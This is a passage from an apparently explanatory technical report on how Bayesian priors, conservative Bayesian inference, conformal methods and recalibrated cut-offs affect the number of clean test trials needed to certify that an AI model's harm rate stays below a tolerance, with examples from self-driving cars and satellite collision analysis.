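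That count is misleading when no harms are observed. The Jeffreys prior has the lower count, yet it requires 107 fewer clean trials than the uniform prior to certify a 1% tolerance at δ = 5%, because it starts with half a harm rather than a whole one. A more useful measure is the number of trials a prior saves in the test at hand. The table gives the number of trials required at this tolerance and δ.

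| Prior on the harm rate p | Probability that p ≤ 1% before testing | Trials needed with no harms | Trials needed with one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 0), matching Clopper–Pearson | undefined | 299 | 473 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1% | 298 | 472 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 6.4% | 191 | about 390 |
| Informative, Beta(1, 200) | 87% | 99 | 273 |
| 1% chance that p = 0, otherwise uniform | 2% | 191 | 472 |
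| 50% chance that p = 0, otherwise uniform | 50.5% | 16 | 472 |

The last two priors put a *point mass* at zero, meaning that they assign some probability to the candidate never doing harm. A point mass of 1% saves as many trials as switching from the uniform prior to Jeffreys. A point mass of 50% reduces the requirement to 16 trials, which a candidate with a harm rate of 2% would pass 72% of the time.

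The point mass at zero has such a strong effect because its likelihood stays at 100% however many clean trials follow, while the likelihood of every other rate falls. One harm rules out a rate of zero, and the requirement goes back to 472 trials. Such a prior can make sense for a simple component that engineers have tried to prove correct. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that support claims that a system has no faults by combining failure-free operation with experience of similar earlier systems. For a chatbot that answers open-ended requests, it is hard to see what could justify even a 1% probability that p is exactly zero.

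Clean trials leave the answer sensitive to the prior because they are likely under any low harm rate. The likelihood of 300 clean trials is 74% at a harm rate of 0.1%, 97% at 0.01% and 99.7% at 0.001%. The data rule out high rates, but the remaining probability of a rate just above 1% depends on how much weight the prior gave the low rates. Observing harms reduces this sensitivity because the likelihood then peaks near the observed rate. The Jeffreys prior requires 36% fewer trials than the uniform prior when there are no harms, 17% fewer with one harm and about 9% fewer with three.

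A developer with "no particular view" also has to choose a prior. The developer might spread the prior evenly over orders of magnitude from one in a million to 1, so that a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as probable as one between 10% and 100%. This prior seems as neutral as the uniform prior, but about 60 clean trials are enough with it, a fifth of the number needed with the uniform prior.

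### Using simulations and earlier systems

An informative prior needs supporting evidence, which usually comes from somewhere other than deployment. Suppose a candidate has completed 1,000 simulated trials without harm. If the developer starts from a uniform prior and counts each simulated trial as a real one, the result is Beta(1, 1001), and the candidate passes the safety test before anyone runs a real trial.

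A common way to discount such evidence is to multiply the earlier counts by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.1, the 1,000 simulated trials count as 100, and the developer needs 198 real ones. With a factor of 0.3, they count as 300, and the developer needs no real trials. The number of real trials needed therefore depends on the factor, which can't be estimated from the simulation alone. Estimating it requires cases where someone has compared simulated harm rates with real ones.

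The developer could also mix two priors, for example with 50% weight on the prior that trusts the simulation and 50% on the uniform prior. Unlike a fixed discount, these weights change by Bayes' rule as real results arrive. After three harms in 100 real trials, the weight on the simulation falls to about 6%. But it falls only if harms occur. If no harms occur, the candidate passes after 16 real trials, as it does with the 50% point mass at zero.

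Using data from earlier systems raises a different problem, because the harm rate can change from one system to the next. If a developer ran 10,000 trials on each of five earlier models, the 50,000 trials give good estimates of those five models' harm rates, but only five data points for predicting a sixth model's rate. A developer who pools the trials and starts from a Beta(1, 50000) prior assumes that all six models share one rate.

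### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can justify a full prior distribution for a harm rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that choosing a distribution for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can largely determine the conclusion when there are few or no failures. In their alternative, *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only part of the prior and assumes the worst case for the rest.

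The assessor states a probability θ that the system meets an *engineering goal* ε, a failure rate well below the rate to be certified. The assessor also states a floor p_l, the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve. For a car, the floor might reflect tyre or engine failures that no software could prevent. Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method as updating each of these priors in the ordinary way and taking the lowest posterior probability that the failure rate is within the tolerance. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

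Zhao and colleagues prove in three steps that, for any tolerance p0 above the goal ε, the worst prior puts probability on only two points.

1. Divide the possible rates into three ranges: up to the goal, from the goal to the tolerance, and above the tolerance. Within each range, the mean value theorem allows a single point to replace the whole curve without changing the posterior probability.
2. Probability in the middle range counts in the system's favour, since those rates meet the tolerance. The worst prior therefore puts none there and moves it all above the tolerance.
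3. Place the good point, x₁, where it explains the data as badly as possible, and the bad point, x₃, where it explains them as well as possible.

With k failures in n trials, the lowest posterior probability that the rate is within the tolerance is

θ x₁^k (1 − x₁)^(n − k) / [θ x₁^k (1 − x₁)^(n − k) + (1 − θ) x₃^k (1 − x₃)^(n − k)].

If there are no failures, the good point is at ε and the bad point is just above p0. In other words, the worst prior assumes that a system that missed its goal is barely unsafe, since that is the hardest kind to catch. Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a posterior probability c:

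n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / ln[ (1 − ε) / (1 − p0) ].

In the running example, suppose the goal is 0.01%, a hundredth of the tolerance. A developer who is 90% sure of having met it needs 76 clean trials. One who is 50% sure needs 296, and one who is 10% sure needs 517. A developer who is more than 95% sure needs none, because the prior alone passes the test.

A posterior probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Someone who starts out 90% confident has prior odds of 9 to 1, so the trials only have to multiply the odds by 2.1 to reach 95%. Someone who starts out 10% confident has prior odds of 1 to 9, so the trials have to multiply the odds by 171.

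### 69 million miles or 476 million

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study had used classical statistics to calculate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. At the time of the 2020 paper, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles.

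For the engineering goal, Zhao and colleagues took a fatality rate a hundred times lower than the human one. With 90% prior confidence in that goal, the car needs 69 million fatality-free miles. With 10%, it needs 476 million. The conservative method requires as many miles as the classical one when prior confidence is about one half, and fewer when it is higher. It is therefore conservative only about the parts of the prior that the assessor left open, and it uses the assessor's prior confidence, θ, without adjustment.

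That makes the source of θ the main weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that had no safety faults, then lowering it to account for doubts about the records. They also suggest adding a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can check by conventional methods. Neither suggestion leads easily to 90%. Showing by driving alone, at 95% confidence, that one earlier design met the goal would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles. Building the historical record to justify the discount would therefore take far more miles than the discount saves, unless the backup system is simple enough for other kinds of proof. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to support beliefs this strong.

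The conservative method also requires much more evidence once failures occur. In one of their examples, a car has had 43 fatalities, and the claim is that its fatality rate is 20% below the human rate. A uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 78.9 billion. After a failure, the worst prior moves its good point down to the floor p_l. A failure would be very unlikely at that rate, so observing one is strong evidence that the system is bad. In the running example, a single harm raises the requirement from 76 trials to 992 if the floor is one in a million, or to 764 if it is one in 100,000. The developer may have given the floor little thought, since it has no effect when the data contain no failures.

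With these beliefs, no amount of failure-free driving can support a rate below the engineering goal, ε. The assessor did not specify how probability is distributed below ε, so the worst prior puts all the probability of meeting the goal at ε itself. This is reasonable, but it means that an assessor who sets a less demanding goal can only certify a weaker bound.

These figures all depend on the assumption that the car does not change and that its miles are independent and equally risky. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation and treat changes of version or city separately, as the section on reused test data discusses. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* reports later work that uses the conservative method to estimate how much a mistaken independence assumption affects an assessment. It also describes staged deployment,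 in which a fleet starts small and grows as safe operation strengthens the predictions.

### A worst case for one question only

Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one quantity can be too optimistic for another. For example, someone might want the expected harm rate instead of the probability that the rate is within the tolerance. The worst prior for the expected rate also has two points, with the good one at ε, but its bad point depends on the number of trials. The bad point must be high enough to raise the expected rate substantially, yet low enough that the algorithm could plausibly have passed the test.

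The error can be large in a short test. If the developer has 90% prior confidence in the 0.01% goal and sees ten clean trials, the worst prior for the probability of meeting the 1% tolerance has its bad point just above 1%. The posterior probability is then 91%, and the candidate fails. The worst prior for the expected harm rate has its bad point near 9.5%. If the developer reuses that prior to test the tolerance, the posterior probability is 96%, and the candidate passes after ten trials when it should need 76. The posterior is higher because ten clean trials are fairly good evidence against a 9.5% harm rate but almost none against a rate of 1.01%.

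Reusing the prior in the other direction also fails. With the bad point just above 1%, the expected harm rate after ten clean trials is 0.10%, but the worst case is 0.38%. An assessor who wants conservative answers to both questions has to solve a separate worst-case problem for each.

### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

Another response to the problem is to look for a posterior that doesn't depend on the prior. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) combines conformal prediction with Bayesian quadrature. Conformal prediction is a family of frequentist methods that use held-out data to set a threshold that keeps a model's average error on new cases below a target. Bayesian quadrature estimates the area under a curve from a few known points by putting a prior on the curve, often a Gaussian process (introduced in a later section).

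Average harm is also the area under a curve that plots the harm scores of all future cases, ranked from least to most harmful along an axis from 0 to 1. The n test results are points on this curve, and their unknown positions along the axis divide it into n + 1 intervals. If the trials are independent draws from the deployment distribution and scores vary continuously, the interval widths follow a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, in which every way of dividing the axis is equally likely. This holds whatever the distribution of harm.

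Snell and Griffiths then assume the worst about the curve between the points. Each slice gets the harm score at its upper end, and the last slice gets B, the highest score possible. The average harm is then at most

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + U₂ℓ₂ + … + Uₙℓₙ + Uₙ₊₁B,

where the ℓ are the observed scores in increasing order and the U are the random widths. The safety bound is the 95% quantile of L⁺, which a computer can find by simulating the widths.

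For yes/no harms, this bound is the same as Clopper–Pearson's. If k of n trials show harm, k + 1 of the slices have a score of 1 and the rest have 0. The total width of those k + 1 slices follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, as in Clopper–Pearson, so a test with no harms again needs 299 trials. The new method is more useful for graded harms. If 1 is the worst score, a single mild harm with a score of 0.1 raises the requirement from 299 trials to 309, while counting it as a full harm would raise it to 473.

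Standard conformal risk control uses the mean of L⁺, whereas Snell and Griffiths use its 95% quantile. In the running example, the mean is (k + 1)/(n + 1), which falls to 1% after only 99 clean trials. A candidate exactly at the tolerance would pass this test 37% of the time. The rule controls average harm over many calibration sets, so it gives little assurance about any particular set.

Snell and Griffiths ran a synthetic experiment with ten data points per run and a target failure rate of 5%. Conformal risk control exceeded the harm target in 21% of 10,000 runs, and the quantile rule did so in 0.1%. Snell and Griffiths also set thresholds for a model that labels the objects in photographs, using 1,000 calibration images each time. Conformal risk control missed too many objects in 44% of runs, and the quantile rule did so in 5.1%, close to its intended failure rate. A Hoeffding-based method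 never missed too many, but it was more conservative, listing 3.6 labels per image on average against 3.0 for the quantile rule.

The Bayesian interpretation of the quadrature bound is less secure. Snell and Griffiths state that the bound holds for any prior consistent with the data. That claim is too strong if a prior may describe the pool that a candidate comes from. In the earlier pool of 900 barely unsafe candidates and 100 safe ones, the probability of violation after 300 clean trials is 36%. The quadrature bound for the same trials is 0.994%, which would imply a probability below 5% if the claim held for this prior. The two probabilities differ because the Dirichlet distribution describes the slice widths before anyone has seen the results. A Bayesian with that pool as the prior would revise the distribution after 300 clean trials, but the method keeps it unchanged.

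Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, explain why the result still works as a frequentist bound. They call the Dirichlet law an exact frequentist identity, so credibility and confidence "coincide by construction". For yes/no harms, the method therefore avoids choosing a prior by returning a confidence bound, with the same guarantee and limits as any other confidence bound.

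Snell and Griffiths list two further assumptions. The harm scores must have a known maximum, and deployment data must follow the same distribution as the test data. Lou and Luo relax the second by weighting each trial by its type's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. In the earlier example, difficult requests make up 5% of the test and 25% of deployment, so each difficult trial gets a weight of 5 and each ordinary one a weight of about 0.8. By the standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², 300 such trials have an *effective sample size* of about 163. The bound from a clean test therefore rises from 0.994% to about 1.8%, and the candidate no longer passes.

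This correction is valid only if the weights are right and each type of request is as risky in deployment as it was in the test. Lou and Luo bound the error that comes from estimating the weights, but they note that unlabelled deployment data can't be used to detect a change in the risk itself. In their experiments, the unweighted method violated its target more often as the calibration set grew, because more data narrowed its estimate around the wrong harm rate.

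A prior can also help a frequentist method without weakening its guarantee. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes methods that use a Bayesian model to design the score and conformal prediction to provide the guarantee. A good prior makes the intervals shorter and a bad one makes them wider, but they stay valid either way. A developer could similarly use a prior to choose the stakes in a betting bound. If harm is very rare under the prior, large stakes make sense, and if the prior is wrong, the developer will need more trials.

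### Leaving out nuisance parameters

A Bayesian analysis of graded harms normally needs a prior over the entire distribution of severities, even if the tester only wants the average. Statisticians call the other features of the distribution *nuisance parameters*. *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (Ritmeester, 2026; titled *Non-parametric finite-sample credible intervals with one-dimensional priors* in its January version) shows how to compute a credible interval without a prior over them.

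Ritmeester's method reduces the data to a single summary before applying Bayes' rule. The summary's distribution must depend only on the quantity of interest, or the tester must be able to bound that distribution for each value of the quantity. The tester then needs a prior only on that quantity. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because 95% belief in the interval is justified for someone who has seen only the interval, whereas 95% belief in an ordinary 95% credible interval is justified for someone who shares the prior and has seen all the data.

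For a harm rate, the natural summary is the number of harms, which follows a binomial distribution. The posterior is then the Beta posterior from the start of this section. The result therefore doesn't change any numbers for yes/no harms, but it does justify computing a harm rate without a prior over the length, topic and wording of the prompts, which testers routinely ignore. However, a reader who then reads the transcripts and finds that every prompt was about cooking may reasonably reject the 95% figure.

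The method still needs a prior on the harm rate, with all the sensitivity shown in the table above. It would help most with the average of graded harms, but there it needs more data when samples are large. Ritmeester adds random noise to the sample average, then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the distribution of the result. For large samples, the 95% intervals are 49% wider than ordinary Hoeffding intervals, so matching their width takes about 2.2 times as much data. In small samples, the prior can make the method's intervals narrower than the ordinary ones.

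Ritmeester also shows that the result of any frequentist test can be used as a *Bayes factor*, the number by which a reader should multiply their prior odds. For the earlier test that passed 80% of safe candidates and 5% of unsafe ones, the Bayes factor is 16, whatever the nuisance parameters are. A developer could publish this number and let readers apply it to their own prior odds.

The guaranteed factor depends on how "safe" is defined, because the tester has to use the lowest pass rate among all the harm rates that count as safe. If "safe" means any harm rate up to 1%, the lowest pass rate for the 300-trial test is 5%, at a harm rate of 1%, and the guaranteed factor is 1. The factor of 16 applies only if "safe" means a harm rate of about 0.07% or less and the reader ignores rates between 0.07% and 1%. The tester therefore still needs some belief about how safe the safe candidates are,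 much like the engineering goal in conservative Bayesian inference.

### What a prior statement must contain

Drug regulators have had to decide what they want to see before they accept a prior. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods for clinical trials. The guidance covers borrowing data from earlier trials, choosing success criteria and evaluating how the trial design performs, according to the agency's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026) says that companies should specify their priors, success criteria and simulations in advance. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, adds that companies must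 justify how they use earlier data and show that doing so won't bias the results.

The developer of a model should write a statement of the prior before seeing any test results. The statement should define what counts as harm and which population of requests the harm rate refers to. It should give the prior in numbers, including the probability of violation before testing, since a reader can't infer this from a name like "Jeffreys" or "weakly informative". If the prior draws on simulations or earlier systems, the statement should give the raw counts, how much the developer discounted them, and why. If the developer uses a worst-case prior, the statement should name the quantity for which that prior is worst.

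The statement should also express the prior as an equivalent number of trials and show how much the result changes under priors other people might hold. A short statement might read as follows.

> We count a response as harmful if two of three raters label it harmful, and we draw requests at random from last month's traffic. Before testing, we used the attached record of earlier models to assign a 50% probability to a harm rate of 0.01% or less. We also assumed that no model's harm rate could be below one in a million. Under the worst prior that fits these beliefs, we need 296 trials without harm to reach 95% probability that the rate is at most 1%. A reader who assigns 10% instead of 50% would need 517. If one trial shows harm, we need 1,211 trials in total.

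This lets a sceptic reject the 50% and still use the test results. The sentence about harm also commits the developer before anyone knows whether it will matter. The statement doesn't include how often the rule would pass an unsafe model, so the developer has to calculate that separately.

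## Checking how often a credible bound certifies an unsafe system

A credible bound doesn't limit how often a test passes an unsafe candidate, but anyone who knows the rule for passing can calculate how often it does. The prior determines which results pass, and a frequentist calculation then gives the probability of those results at any fixed harm rate.

### The calculation, prior by prior

1. Write down the whole rule, including the number of trials, the prior and the largest posterior probability of violation that still passes.
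2. List the results that pass.
3. Choose true values that violate the constraint, starting just beyond the tolerance.
4. At each of these values, compute the probability of a passing result, or simulate the test many times and count the passes.
5. Report the highest.

With a Beta prior on a harm rate, more harms always make a violation more probable, so the passing results are those with k* harms or fewer. The false certification rate at a true rate p is then

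F(p) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to k*.

F falls as p rises, so the worst case is at the 1% boundary. The table applies the formula to priors from the previous section, using for each prior the shortest test that can certify a system if no harms occur.

| Prior | Clean trials needed | Pass rate just above 1% | Pass rate at 2% | Pass rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case prior, 10% confident of a 0.01% rate | 517 | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
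| Uniform | 298 | 5.0% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Jeffreys | 191 | 15% | 2.1% | under 0.01% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 200) | 99 | 37% | 14% | 0.6% |
| Worst-case prior, 90% confident of a 0.01% rate | 76 | 47% | 22% | 2.0% |
| Even over orders of magnitude | about 60 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 50% chance that p = 0, otherwise uniform | 16 | 85% | 72% | 44% |

All seven tests use δ = 5%. The Jeffreys test passes a barely unsafe candidate with probability 0.99^191, or 14.7%, which is almost three times δ. The uniform test passes such a candidate almost exactly 5% of the time. The last test has a nearly 50% chance of passing a candidate that does harm once in 20 uses.

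As in the earlier 45-trial example, a correct prior doesn't prevent this. Even if candidates come from the Beta(1, 200) distribution, the 99-trial test passes about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

For more complicated tests, the developer has to estimate the rate of false certification by simulation. With 10,000 simulated tests, an estimate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. With several unknown quantities, the worst case may not lie at an obvious boundary, so the developer has to search a grid of unsafe values. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so it's worth simulating the worst point again with fresh random numbers.

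### When the two error rates agree

The uniform prior works well here because its bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound computed with just one extra clean trial. At a 1% tolerance, that extra trial can raise the false certification rate to at most about 5.05%.

This agreement holds only for upper bounds. Suppose a regulator uses the same uniform prior to ban any candidate whose harm rate is above 1% with 95% posterior probability. One harm in 34 trials is then enough for a ban, and a candidate exactly at the 1% tolerance has a 29% chance of causing at least one harm in 34 trials and being banned. The uniform prior is weighted towards high harm rates, which makes certification harder and bans too easy.

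Statisticians call a prior *matching* if its credible bounds have nearly the right coverage. Welch and Peers showed in 1963 that, for smooth models with one unknown quantity and continuous data, the Jeffreys prior is the matching prior for one-sided bounds. Its coverage error shrinks as 1/n, while the error for other priors generally shrinks as 1/√n.

The 15% in the table is consistent with this result because the theorem assumes continuous data, whereas harms come in whole numbers. The pass rate therefore jumps each time the rule allows one more harm. Under the Jeffreys prior, the pass rate at the boundary falls from 14.7% at 191 trials to 2.0% at 389, then rises to 9.8% at about 390, when the rule starts to allow one harm. It averages about 6% over test lengths from 191 to 389. The peaks shrink slowly as the test allows more harms, to 8% with three harms (about 700 trials) and 6% with 20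 (about 2,840 trials).

A developer who chooses the shortest test that can pass is choosing a length at which the false certification rate peaks. With 300 trials, the Jeffreys test still requires zero harms to pass, and its false certification rate is 4.9%, the same as Clopper–Pearson's.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem from the first section covers a much wider range of priors in large samples, but it requires a correct, smooth model in which different parameter values predict different data. The number of parameters must stay fixed, and the true value must lie strictly inside the permitted range. The prior must also have a positive, continuous density around the true value. Under these conditions, the posterior approaches a normal curve whose centre and width match those of a good frequentist estimate.

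Safety tests are often far from this limit even when they satisfy the theorem's conditions. A candidate whose harm rate equals the tolerance produces about three harms in 300 trials, and a posterior based on so few events is skewed. When harms are rare, the number of harms is a better guide than the number of trials to how well the theorem applies.

Much of the practical advice on binomial intervals concerns two-sided intervals, which leave some error at each end. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found that the standard textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, has erratic coverage, and that the usual rules for when it is safe can't be trusted. For small samples, it recommended either the Jeffreys interval or an older frequentist interval due to Wilson. The follow-up, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial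 proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), also examined average coverage over a spread of true rates. Good two-sided or average coverage is a sensible reason to use the Jeffreys prior in an error bar, but it doesn't guarantee the error rate of a one-sided test at a 1% boundary, as the 191-trial example shows.

### Small evaluations of language models

The same averaging affects a recent comparison of intervals for an AI model's accuracy on small benchmarks, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. The textbook 95% interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often on smaller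 benchmarks. Wilson's interval and the credible interval from a uniform prior both contained it close to 95% of the time, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

The result is good evidence against the textbook interval but weak evidence for the Bayesian one. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian analysis used as its prior, and a correctly computed 95% credible interval always has 95% coverage when averaged over its own prior. They also simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. The credible intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones in these simulations, but that is a low standard.

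A safety test also needs good coverage at true rates near 1%, which have little effect on coverage averaged over all rates from 0 to 100%. At a true rate of 1% with 100 trials, the textbook interval has 63% coverage because it collapses to zero when no failures occur, as the t bound does. The uniform-prior interval has 92% coverage under the same conditions.

A developer comparing two models can face the opposite problem. Fisher's exact test guarantees its coverage for every pair of true rates, but Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too wide on small benchmarks. They cite a 1969 result by Altham that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, one favoring a perfect model and the other a model that always fails. The frequentist guarantee therefore widens the intervals roughly as much as those priors would.

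### A wrong model

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks whose questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. Answers within a cluster tend to be right or wrong together. Their Bayesian model gave each cluster its own accuracy, scattered around an overall average. It was the only method they tried, including a credible interval that ignored the clusters, that had the right coverage at every sample size. But the model matched the process that generated the data, and a developer can't count on that.

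Suppose instead that in the earlier safety test, with 30 prompts in ten versions each, when one version of a prompt causes harm, each of the others has only about a 50% chance of doing so. Under the Bowyer model with this correlation, a barely unsafe candidate completes all 300 trials without causing harm 41% of the time. The uniform-prior and Clopper–Pearson bounds both certify it whenever this happens.

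More data can make a wrong model more dangerous, as it did with the mismatched test mix. Suppose the raters who label harm catch only 60% of it, but the analysis assumes that they catch everything. A barely unsafe candidate then shows harm in about 0.6% of trials. It has a 16% chance of passing the 300-trial test and a 73% chance of passing a 3,000-trial test that allows 20 harms. Haußmann and colleagues classify this kind of error as systematic, because it persists with unlimited data until someone corrects the model. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't remove the error, because the prior's influence fades but leaves a precise estimate of only the harm that raters catch.

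A developer checking a credible bound should therefore simulate data from other models as well as the one used in the analysis. Simulating 300 independent trials would give a false certification rate of 4.9% for both of these tests.

### Many parameters

A prior can look modest for each of many quantities and still be overwhelming for their average.

Suppose a developer divides requests into 50 equally common topics and gives each topic's harm rate an independent Beta(0.5, 99.5) prior. This prior leaves substantial uncertainty about any one topic, with a mean of 0.5% and a 16% chance that the rate is above 1%. But the constraint applies to the overall rate, which is the average over the 50 topics. Independent uncertainties largely cancel in an average, so the prior probability that the overall rate exceeds 1% is less than one in 10,000. The test therefore certifies every candidate before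 anyone runs a trial, including every unsafe one, so its false certification rate is 100%.

A uniform prior on each topic's harm rate errs toward caution instead. After 300 clean trials, six in each topic, the posterior mean of the overall harm rate is 12.5%. Certification would take about 6,000 clean trials, compared with 298 for a uniform prior on the overall rate. Both per-topic priors treat the topics' rates as independent, but the rates probably rise and fall together because they all belong to the same model.

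Adding topics as the data grow also breaks the condition that the number of unknowns stays fixed. If each new topic comes with only six trials, its prior always carries about the same weight relative to its data. The developer can catch the problem by computing what the prior implies for the overall rate. The developer should also check the false certification rate on unsafe candidates, including some whose harm is spread evenly across topics and others whose harm is concentrated in one.

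### Nonlinear constraints and a collision that the posterior can't see

A prior can produce misleading results even with two unknowns and a correct model, if the unsafe values occupy a small region. The standard example comes from *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017), which studies how operators decide whether two satellites are about to collide.

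Distances are in collision radii, where one radius is the combined size of the two satellites. Let θ be the true offset between the satellites at closest approach, in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. They collide if |θ| ≤ 1. Tracking gives an estimate y, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ in each of the two directions. With a flat prior, which treats every offset as equally plausible, the posterior for θ is normal, centred on y with the same σ.

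The posterior probability of a collision is the share of this distribution inside a circle of radius 1. It is highest when the circle is at the centre of the distribution, which happens when y = 0 and the satellites appear to be heading straight for each other. Even then it is only

1 − exp(−1 / (2σ²)).

With σ = 5, that is 1 − exp(−0.02), or 1.98%. The posterior probability of no collision is therefore at least 98% for any tracking data. A test that certifies safety at 95% posterior probability passes every pair of satellites, including those about to collide. The same happens for any σ above about 3.1.

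At σ = 10 the minimum is 99.5%, so worse tracking makes the satellites look safer. Operators call this *probability dilution*. Here σ measures errors in tracking, and less accurate tracking doesn't change a satellite's path. Balch and colleagues point out that the dilution would make sense if σ instead measured real randomness in the satellites' paths, since a random push could prevent a collision.

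The flat prior causes the error by counting the noise twice. The noise inflates the squared length of the estimate by 2σ² on average, and the posterior variance adds another 2σ². For a head-on collision with σ = 5, the posterior's expected squared distance averages 100, as though the satellites would pass about ten radii apart. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, connects the problem with Charles Stein's 1959 work on estimating the length of a vector. The inflation grows with the number of dimensions, so flat priors cause larger errors in higher-dimensional problems.

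Balch and colleagues prove that every posterior with a bounded density has some version of this weakness. Their *false confidence theorem* holds for any true value θ and for any level of belief 1 − α and frequency q below 100%. For each choice of these three, there is a set A that does not contain θ, but to which the posterior gives a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction q of repeated datasets.

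Because the posterior density is bounded, some number η is larger than its peak in at least a fraction q of datasets. In those datasets, a region of volume α/η around the true parameter θ has posterior probability at most α. Everything outside the region therefore has posterior probability at least 1 − α, even though θ is inside it. This proof works for any sample size.

This theorem is easy to overrate, because the set A depends on the unknown θ and may be a claim that nobody would test, such as "the harm rate differs from its true value by more than a millionth". The theorem doesn't change the uniform prior's 5% error rate for the claim "p is at most 1%". Martin agrees that such sets may not matter on their own, but he worries more that users generally don't know which of their questions have this problem.

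In his experience, the affected questions usually concern nonlinear functions of the unknowns. In one of his examples, each dataset has ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, so the true ratio of standard deviation to mean is 10. In most of 1,000 simulated datasets, the posterior gave a probability near 100% to the false claim that this ratio is at most 9, even though specialists had derived the prior for estimating it. A constraint on a drone's distance from a power line, or on harms per completed task, is also nonlinear in the quantities a developer would estimate, so a simulation is worthwhile before anyone relies on the posterior.

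### Recalibrating the cut-off

The simplest fix keeps the prior and the posterior but lowers the cut-off for the posterior probability of violation. The developer treats that probability as a score and sets the cut-off so that even the unsafe system most likely to pass does so at most 5% of the time.

For the satellites with σ = 5, the hardest collision to detect is a glancing one at |θ| = 1. To certify such a collision as safe no more than 5% of the time, the operator must require a posterior collision probability below about 0.1%, which means an estimated miss distance of at least 12.4 radii. With this threshold, the test still certifies about 95% of encounters at a true distance of 20 radii and about 40% at 10 radii.

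A cut-off calibrated for one noise level fails at another. If σ doubles to 10 and the operator keeps the 0.1% cut-off, about 20% of glancing collisions pass. Balch and colleagues found the same problem with a NASA group's threshold, which treats a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. This threshold flags 91% of head-on collisions at σ = 10, 65% at σ = 20, and none above about σ = 34. For objects with a combined radius of five metres, σ = 34 corresponds to a tracking error of 170 metres, and tracking errors are usually in the hundreds of metres.

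Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a confidence region around the estimated offset and moving the satellite if the region overlaps the collision zone. With σ = 5, a 95% region is a circle of radius 12.2, so the operator certifies the satellite as safe only if the estimated miss distance is above 13.2 radii. This rule is slightly stricter than the recalibrated cut-off, but it adjusts to the noise automatically.

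For yes/no harms and a fixed number of trials, recalibration turns a Bayesian test with any Beta prior into the Clopper–Pearson test. Every Beta prior ranks the possible results in the same order, from no harms upwards, so the calibrated test allows as many harms as the 5% limit permits. With the Jeffreys prior and 299 clean trials, for example, the posterior probability of violation is 1.4%. If the developer adopts that as the cut-off, the shortest test grows from 191 trials to 299, and the prior no longer saves any trials.

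A calibrated prior can still help when the results can be ranked in more than one way. With graded harms or several topics, the prior can determine whether two mild harms count for more than one serious harm, and a well-chosen prior makes safe candidates more likely to pass.

### Intervals that use a prior and keep their coverage

Yu and Hoff's *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (2018) uses a prior to shape a confidence interval, building on a method that John Pratt published in 1963.

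A 95% confidence interval is the set of values that a 5% test would not reject. The test of each value can reject estimates that are too low or too high, and the 5% can be split between those two sides in any proportion. The ordinary interval gives 2.5% to each. Yu and Hoff let the split vary with the value being tested, and choose it to make the interval as short as possible on average under the prior. Each test still has a 5% error rate, so the interval has 95% coverage at every true value, even if the prior is wrong. With several groups, they estimate each group's prior from the other groups' data, so that the prior is independent of the data it is used with.

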